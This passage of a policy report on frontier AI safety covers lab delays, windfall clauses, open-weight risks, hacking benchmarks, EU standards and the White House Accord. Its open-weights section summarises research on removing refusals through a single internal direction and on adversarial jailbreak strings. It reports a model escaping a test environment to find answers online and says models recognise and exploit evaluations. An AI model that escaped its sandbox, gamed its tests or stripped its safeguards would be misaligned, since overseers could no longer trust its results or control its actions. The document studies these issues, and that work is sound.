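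The delay may reduce the danger very little. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group from which Gan took his main assumptions, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals haven't stopped training. In September, Amodei had argued for much more time, saying that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

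The estimate doesn't capture everything the delay might achieve. Six weeks of better security could stop someone from stealing the next model, even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as before. But the delay cost Anthropic less than it would have a month earlier, when the company still had shares to sell. The halt on general releases may cost more, because customers can switch to a rival's newer model while Claude stays the same. How long Anthropic maintains the halt after losing customers would be better evidence about the company's promises than the announcement is.

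### How a windfall clause changes the prize

A windfall clause would reduce the rewards of racing instead of relying on a company to resist them. A lab that has promised to donate most of any extreme profits has less to gain by cutting back on safety to win them, and it loses less if a rival wins, as long as the rival has made the same promise.

Bova and colleagues worked out how far the promise reduces enmity, or how much a lab minds losing:

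new enmity = old enmity × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Here τ is the share of the winnings that the labs promise to give away, and d measures how little they value the donations. A dollar for the chosen causes is worth as much to the labs as a dollar of profit if d is 0, and nothing if d is 1.

A windfall clause, in which labs promise to give away part of their winnings, works only if the labs care about where the money goes. The two labs from *Racing to the Precipice* have an enmity of 0.8, a capability gap of 0.2 and a 75% chance of disaster. If both promise to give away 80% of the winnings and value the donations fully, enmity falls to 0.16. This is smaller than the capability gap, so the leader can choose complete safety. If they value the donations half as much as profit, enmity falls to 0.27 and the chance of disaster to 25%. If they don't value the donations at all, nothing changes, because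 the promise reduces the value of winning and the value of avoiding a disaster in the same proportion.

No lab wants to be the only one to give its winnings away, so a windfall clause could take effect only after every competitor had signed. Making the winner pay would be harder, since a company with extreme profits might have the power to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues found that labs would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but OpenAI's history is less encouraging. Its profit cap was similar to a windfall clause for a single company, and OpenAI removed it six years after adopting it, while it was still losing money and needed more money from investors.

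Today's pledges are smaller. Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their shares, about 8% of the company, to charity, and Anthropic has pledged at least another 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If both labs in the example gave away 13% of the winnings and valued the donations fully, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 71%. If both gave away 26%, the size of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, it would fall to 66%. The change is larger for the founders, since each keeps only a fifth of the money, but they would still have the power and prestige of winning.

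## What open releases have done to safety so far

Unlike most of a company's decisions about safety, publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed. Outside researchers have made good use of published weights, as supporters of openness expected, and criminals have exploited them, as opponents expected. It is hard to say which has mattered more, partly because criminals hide their results instead of publishing them as researchers do.

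### What researchers learned from open weights

Some of the clearest evidence on how models refuse dangerous requests comes from open-weight models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 of them. The researchers averaged the numbers each model computes internally while reading harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages. When they removed this difference from a model's calculations, the model answered requests it would normally refuse, and when they added it, the model refused even harmless requests.

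Someone using a company's chatbot sees only its answers, so they could not find or flip this switch. The discovery showed developers how fragile refusal training was, but it also gave anyone with a model's weights a cheap way to turn off its refusals.

Work on open models has also exposed faults in closed ones. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for odd-looking strings of text that make a model comply with a request it should refuse. They used the weights of open models to calculate which changes to a string would make a harmful answer more likely. Some of the resulting strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. Criminals can use the same approach, which Bengio and colleagues list among the risks of open weights.

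Safety research on open models is more useful when the model is nearly as capable as the best closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

Government testers can also do less without the weights. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had not yet released the weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability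 was less certain because it rested on a single test.

Outside researchers can do some studies without published weights. Some companies let customers retrain a closed model through an online service, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies of how retraining weakens safeguards used such services. Studies of whether a model is safer if it never sees dangerous material need more than weights, because researchers have to control the training data.

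### What people have done to cause harm

The best-documented harm is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block such requests and ban the people who make them, but it can't do either when someone runs a private copy.

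People have also retrained thousands of open-weight text models to switch off their safeguards, and have built some versions specifically for malicious tasks. The number of modified models is a poor measure of harm, because some users want an unrestricted model for fiction or research.

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This counts as harm from open weights only if the hackers ran their own copy of the model. If they used DeepSeek's online service, the company could have monitored and banned them, as Anthropic did with the hackers it caught using Claude.

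The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse, but nobody has a reliable count. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for criminal use and publish what it finds, while the developer of an open model has no records of what people do with their own copies. Published cases may therefore make closed models look more popular with criminals than they are.

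*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) said that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The cases described here are serious crimes, but none is the kind of catastrophe that advocates of withholding capabilities fear most.

Open models can cause accidents too. A hospital that retrains one on its own records may weaken the model's safeguards without noticing, because even harmless training data can have this effect. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) include this among the risks of open release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open-weight models itself, but recent incidents fit the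 framework's view. The open model Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a test's answers online, and closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic had done worse in earlier escapes.

### Why nobody can recall a model

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them. If the developer discovers a danger, websites that host the weight files can delete them. That keeps many casual users from getting the model, but not someone who already has a copy or knows where to find one.

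A developer can undo a bad update to a closed model for every user, which it cannot do with an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched everyone back to the earlier version. If the same problem had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and left each user to decide whether to install it.

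Safeguards are hard to preserve for a similar reason. Some are separate programs that check requests and answers, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Others are behaviors the model learned in training, such as refusing to help build a bomb. More training can reverse these, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process slow and expensive.

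The size of the largest models offers some protection against misuse. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November 2026, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A home computer can't run a model that large, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of such models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. That excludes many petty criminals, but not the governments and organised gangs that can do the most damage.

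### Marginal risk

Someone who misuses an open model might have done as much harm without it. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other technologies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacker has a 3% chance of breaking into a hospital's network without AI. With the best AI already available to him, including older open models and closed models whose filters he can get around, his chance is 10%. A new open model raises it to 12%. The new model's marginal risk is the 2 percentage points it adds to what he could already do with existing AI, although his chance is 9 points higher than it would be without AI.

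This is the right way to judge a single release, but it can hide a trend. If five releases in a row each add 2 percentage points, the hacker's chance rises from 10% to 20%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, even though together the releases have doubled that chance. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation.

The result also depends on what the open model is compared with. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By this standard, an open model adds no risk as long as some closed model is better at hacking. But most hackers can't use a closed model at full strength, because its owner filters requests and bans abusers. The British and American agencies switched off the closed models' safeguards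 before comparing them with Kimi K3. They also found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Closed models' filters block some harmful requests but not all, so the fair comparison is between an open model and the help that criminals can still get from a closed one. An open model that is less capable than frontier models may still be the best hacking tool that many criminals can get.

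Open-weight models can also make attempted cyberattacks cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make more than 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

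### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI did this with two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

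| Estimate | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues | 5 to 22 months | Various tasks |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Up to about a year | An index of 39 tests |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking |
| Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026 | 3 to 12 months | Common tests, varying by subject |

AISI's figure for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Mozilla's more recent estimate of just over four months is at the lower end of these ranges.

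The estimates differ partly because open models are closer to the frontier in some subjects than in others. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with three strong closed models: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of its results, as IT之家 reported them, were:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best of the three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 51.7 | 46.3 |
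| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming and computer tasks) | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| HLE-Diamond (difficult academic questions) | 39.4 | 65.8 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 74.7 | 100 |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | 20.7 | 42.4 |

Programming results alone suggest that open models have caught up with closed ones. But Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the comparisons with closed models are not like for like, because the scores come from a mix of public rankings, other companies' documents and Moonshot's own tests.

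Estimates of the closed labs' lead also depend on which closed models are counted. Some, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, were released only to selected organisations, and labs may use a model privately for months before announcing it. Counting from public release dates therefore understates this lead.

Sudden advances also make it harder to predict how long open models will take to catch up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before that jump, but this was little evidence of how long open models would take to match the later ones. In July, Kimi K3 still looked far behind. On 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. But by November,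 Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* described Kimi K3's successor as only a few points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking test.

AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A four-month gap is enough for a software company that fixes faults in a week, but may be far too short for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

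### Protections built into training

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant material from its training data. This protection is more durable than safeguards that people can retrain the model to ignore. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added after training. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call it the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove.

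Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer removes material on a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One of the methods used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A filter that OpenAI's researchers tested with the gpt-oss models was ineffective.

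Hacking is an especially difficult case because a model that can find a fault in a program to repair it has most of what it needs to exploit the fault, and customers pay for models that are good at programming. Moonshot discovered this while training Kimi K3.1 Pro, when the model's hacking ability rose steadily. According to Maier, the company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training.

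Moonshot removed both kinds of material but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

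| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on these tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model still succeeds more than twice as often as Kimi K3, and an attacker who fails to exploit one flaw can try another.

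Moonshot could also point out that DeepSeek's model scored higher, so Moonshot's release added little to what hackers could already download. If every developer is free to reason this way, they can all use one careless release to excuse their own.

Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers have measured what their precautions achieve. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't check the 90.5% figure without the version Moonshot didn't release.

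Like Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba limited what they released. Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. China's government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so the companies may have acted to avoid trouble with regulators. If so, outside pressure can change what open-weight developers release.

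### Whether cheap open models weaken closed labs' safety budgets

If AI companies fund safety research from their profits, a cheap rival could reduce that funding. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that Kimi K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million it writes, a third less than it charged for Kimi K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Customers can also run the model themselves, but companies that earn more than $20 million a year from selling access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

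Open models don't yet seem to have seriously hurt closed labs' sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025, even as open models improved quickly. It might have earned more without them, but a shortage of revenue can't explain why only 6% of its research computing went to safety. If half of its computing spending went to research, that 6% cost a little over 1% of its revenue. Anthropic could lose a lot of business to open models and still afford that safety computing.

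A price war could still hurt safety research indirectly. Anthropic can't cancel most of its contracts for computing power, so if prices fell sharply it would have to reduce other spending, and research that no customer pays for would be easy to cut. Its managers might also shorten testing to stay ahead of models that customers can get almost for free.

If rivals can cheaply copy what an expensive model has learned, a closed lab has less time to earn back its costs, including what it spent on safety. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cited the hacking results as support for the accusation, since the model was much weaker at hacking than its scores on popular tests suggested. That evidence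 is circumstantial, because a company that concentrated on popular tests might produce the same pattern without copying anyone.

### Whether companies disclose more

Moonshot published a technical report and some of its software along with Kimi K3. But Maier found nothing in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro about how much computing power the company used or what data it trained the model on.

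The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help run, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models' data, computing power, risks and use. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The index added new questions and companies that year, which may explain part of the fall. Meta, which was still releasing its models' weights, fell from 60 to 31. IBM, which also publishes weights, scored 95.

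The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after people start using their models. Outsiders need information about training data to check whether a developer has filtered out dangerous material, and information about what happens after release to find out whether its models are causing harm.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could measure marginal risk with a controlled trial. They would randomly assign people with similar skills to three groups and give everyone the same safe substitute for a dangerous task, such as breaking into a test network. One group would have ordinary tools and older open models, another would also have a closed model with its safeguards on, and the third would also have the new open model with its safeguards removed. If 30% of the third group succeeded, compared with 28% of the better of the other two groups,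 the new model would add little risk. The researchers would also need a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, to detect small increases that add up over time.

Reports of real attacks would be more useful if they included which model the attackers used, whether the attackers ran their own copy, and whether they could have done the same with another tool. Security companies often know some of these details. Without them, nobody can tell how many of the attacks CrowdStrike reported across 14 countries depended on open weights.

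Developers who filter training data could report how much time and money it takes to restore the dangerous ability through retraining. If a few hundred dollars of retraining raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 81% to 90%, Moonshot's filtering would deter almost nobody. If it took millions of dollars and a team of specialists, the filtering would be a much stronger safeguard.

The benefits of open releases also need measuring. Closed labs could report which of their safeguards came from outside research on open weights, and whether giving researchers private access to a closed model would have produced the same result. Software companies could count the security holes that defenders found with open models and fixed before anyone exploited them. At present, neither supporters of openness, who cite discoveries, nor opponents, who cite crimes, can say how many of these would have happened without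 open releases.

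## Whether technical standards and audits change what companies do

Some of the evidence missing from the dispute over open models, such as what each developer knows about misuse, would be easier to collect if every developer had to record it the same way. A technical standard can require this, and an audit can check whether a company complies. There is little direct evidence yet on whether standards or audits make frontier AI safer. The first standard to have legal force under the European Union's AI Act took effect in October 2026, and the six companies in the main American agreement have until the end of December to hire auditors.

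### How a standard can reward care

Suppose 50 hospitals would each pay $200,000 a year more for a carefully tested model, and the testing costs its developer $5 million a year. The testing is worth $10 million a year to the hospitals, but they can't see which developers have done it. A careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one, so both charge the same price and the careful one is $5 million a year worse off. If both models undergo the same test and an independent body publishes the results, the careful developer can charge the hospitals the extra $10 million and keep $5 million after paying for the testing.

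A standard also spreads the cost of safety across rivals. Five developers that would each have spent $3 million designing tests can share one design for $600,000 each. If all five have to run the tests, none falls behind the others by running them. In Askell and colleagues' example of two labs, a standard that customers insist on reduces what a careless lab gains when its rival is careful, and an audit gives each lab more confidence that the other is careful.

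A technical standard also gives people outside the company something specific to ask for. A hospital can write the standard into a contract, a court can use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, an insurer can require it for coverage, and a regulator can make it a legal duty.

A company that has met a technical standard has less reason to do more, and it can point to its certificate if something goes wrong. If the standard covers the wrong things, hospitals will pay extra for a certified model that is no safer.

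### Standards for management, testing and connections

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should run its AI work, with policies, responsible staff, risk assessments and regular reviews. An auditor can confirm that a company has these, but two companies with equally good procedures may accept very different levels of risk.

AILuminate is a testing standard from MLCommons, a consortium of industry and academic members. It tests a chatbot with a large set of prompts about subjects such as violent crime and self-harm, then grades it by how often its answers break the benchmark's rules. Buyers can compare the grades directly. But a good grade covers only the dangers in the test, and a chatbot that answers politely may still do damage when it works as an agent with access to other computers.

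The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an interoperability standard that gives AI models from different companies a common way to use outside programs and data, such as a calendar or a database. Its main purpose is convenience, but it also affects safety. If every agent reaches a hospital's records through the same kind of connection, the hospital can log and block requests in one place, whichever company made the agent. But a flaw in the shared design could expose every hospital that uses it.

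None of these three standards sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

### How EN 18286 became part of European law

The AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves much of the detail to standards. The EU has regulated many other products this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The process has five steps:

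1. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard.
2. A committee of experts drafts it.
3. The public and national standards bodies comment on the draft.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

After the fifth step, authorities presume that a company following the standard obeys the matching part of the law.

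EN 18286, written by two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, was the first standard for the AI Act to get that far. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers quality management, including who is responsible for an AI system, what records they keep, and how they control changes to the system over its life. The dates below come from the Commission's reply, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

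| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21 |
| 2023 | The Commission requests standards (it revised the request in 2025) |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems with their detail, structure and scope |
| 30 October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 goes out for public comment |
| 11 June 2026 | The vote on formal approval closes |
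| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes legal effect |

The whole process took more than five years, but the draft was public for less than one of them. CEN and CENELEC couldn't save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission had found it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management. The two have different aims and define risk differently. ISO management standards generally cover risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

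The EU AI Act's quality management rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products like medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. So nobody can yet say whether EN 18286 has changed how companies behave.

EN 18286 may have little effect on frontier labs. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, while the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. A lab that sold a hiring tool could use the standard to show that it managed the tool properly, but the standard wasn't written to assess whether the lab's next model is safe to train.

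### Who writes the drafts and who can read them

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. The committee's internal website lists them and the bodies that appointed them, but not their employers. Seven Commission officials take part as observers. They can advise the experts on the law but can't vote or write the text. Four organisations partly funded by the EU represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions.

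In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21's work. The Commission responded by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission holds no official figures, and outsiders can't check the answers without knowing who employs the experts. An independent expert may also be a consultant to large companies, so the group wanted consultants to name their clients.

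A head count is a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes years of meetings and a big company can pay staff to attend all of them. The EU gives the consumer organisation, ANEC, an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only one part. The environmental coalition seems to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions. But the small-business organisation chairs the working group that drafted EN 18286, and ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed from the beginning.

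Outsiders can read and comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they can't see the earlier versions, the agendas or the minutes. The committee's members promise not to reveal who said what in unminuted discussions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards that form part of EU law. It didn't decide whether the same applies to the minutes or the list of participants, as the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The European Commission says that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

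European Ombudsman Anjinho closed her case on the development of EU standards for AI on 25 November 2026. She did not find maladministration by the Commission, but asked it to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, European Ombudsman, 2026).

### The White House Accord

The United States has taken a faster and looser approach. On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after leaders of several labs agreed that development needed to slow down, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’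 accord*. Each signatory promised four layers of protection, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out:

- Controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any faults.
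- An independent outside auditor who also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

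On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

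The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories have, however, agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The details matter because the second, third and fourth layers only check the first. Suppose one company records everything its agents do and has someone investigate each alarm within an hour, while another reviews 1% of its agents' records once a week. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies have a monitoring control that works as designed. The public would learn little from the audit unless a standard defined how much monitoring was enough.

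The accord could still affect what companies do, because a board committee that has received a written warning from an auditor will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so customers can't use the results to choose between models, and rivals can't use them to check on one another.

### What more safety effort achieves in a race

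Gan used his model of three racing labs to estimate how much the accord's audits could achieve. He couldn't use it to test how well auditors would work, so he assumed that they succeed in making every lab devote more of its computing power to safety research. He then compared labs that race with labs that follow a common rule limiting each lab's capability research.

| Computing power for safety | Capability research by racing labs | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
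|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety's share of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The labs lose part of this benefit by racing faster, because when safety research is better, another month of delay removes less danger.

The faster race only partly explains why the risk stays high. In Gan's model, safety research has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If the labs had kept capability research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe under his formulas would be about 46%. By speeding up, the labs therefore lose about 8 points of a possible 29-point reduction in risk. Most of the remaining gap between 53.6% and 4.1% comes from how fast they were already racing.

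The model probably exaggerates how much the labs would speed up. The labs put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into capability research, which leaves none for customers. They lose no money by this in the model, but a real company needs revenue, so it might move some computing power from capability research to safety instead of taking it all from customers, which would slow the race.

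The accord doesn't set any share for safety, let alone 25%, which is far above the 6% of research computing that Anthropic reported.

Audits could do more if they affected when a company was allowed to proceed. A company can meet a requirement to do more safety research without slowing down, but a limit on risk, which would also apply to its rivals, may force it to wait. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a stricter system of this kind, in which outside assessors estimate the risk at each company and the government sets a limit on it. The forecasters judged that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75%, the figure Gan took from the scenario, to about 40%. Gan also used that judgement as an input, so his results can't confirm it.

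### Whether companies write weak rules for themselves

Critics of self-regulation can object to the accord because the companies develop the standards, hire their own auditors and can keep the results private. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes one auditor's findings can look for another.

It may also be hard to find auditors whom everyone trusts. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that competitors may not accept METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Many safety research groups employ former lab staff or use the labs' models for free. Olson notes that self-regulation has worked in plenty of industries but has a mixed record in technology, and cites Meta's "largely toothless" Oversight Board as a failure.

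Government involvement doesn't guarantee openness either. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss regulating frontier models. The government kept the rulebook private, and smaller labs objected (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Companies can't prepare for rules they haven't seen, so this kind of secrecy favours those that attended the meeting.

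The European case is some evidence that industry does not always get the rules it wants. When the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, companies that already followed that standard lost an easy way to comply with the Act. The Commission also sent its criticisms of the other drafts back to JTC 21. It checks finished standards against criteria that include wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can repeat. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard even after the Commission has approved it, and the Commission can then restrict its use or withdraw it. Nobody has similar power over the standards the accord's signatories write.

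Excluding companies from the committee would create another problem, because they know how their systems work and will have to use the standard. Without them, regulators and campaigners might ask for tests that nobody can perform. It is more practical to let industry help write the rules and have someone else decide whether the rules are good enough.

The European evidence can't show whether companies weakened EN 18286 during drafting. That would require comparing early drafts with the final text and knowing who asked for each change, and both the drafts and the names are private. Corporate Europe Observatory proposes publishing the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. This seems worth doing even if the group's suspicions are wrong, because the Commission would then have better evidence than a questionnaire.

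California has passed laws that create a process for validating auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Illinois requires safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation. Validation can keep out unqualified auditors, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient qualified one. A regulator could prevent that by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

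A weak standard could still burden small companies, as critics of regulatory capture fear. For example, a rule that required 500 pages of paperwork but no difficult tests would be expensive for a start-up without holding any company to a high standard.

### Whether standards arrive too late

JTC 21 began work in June 2021, 17 months before ChatGPT's launch, and its progress has been slow. The Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them by 16 months, partly so that the standards could be ready. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

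Most of JTC 21's work is unfinished. It has published 18 documents and is still developing 35, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management standard was still a draft for comment in May 2026. The logging standard, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, went out for comment the same month, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists May 2027 as the forecast publication date.

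Testing standards can also become outdated because models can change faster than the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A fixed test could become misleading within a year while companies continued to advertise their results. A management standard lasts longer because it can require a company to test for dangerous abilities without specifying how. However, outsiders can learn less about the model from a company's compliance when the standard leaves more decisions to the company.

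CEN and CENELEC have tried to go faster. In October 2025 they gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also agreed that a standard could skip the final vote if the response to the public draft was favourable. Comments on that draft would then wait for the next version. Skipping the vote would therefore save time but disadvantage outsiders, since companies might use a flawed text for years after a consumer group had spotted a serious gap.

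On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a broader reform of European standards. It would set clearer deadlines, allow more use of alternative technical specifications, increase transparency and make certain standards free to read, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The Commission hopes to cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four. That would help makers of products that change slowly, but four years is still far too long for frontier AI, since ChatGPT didn't exist four years before EN 18286 took effect.

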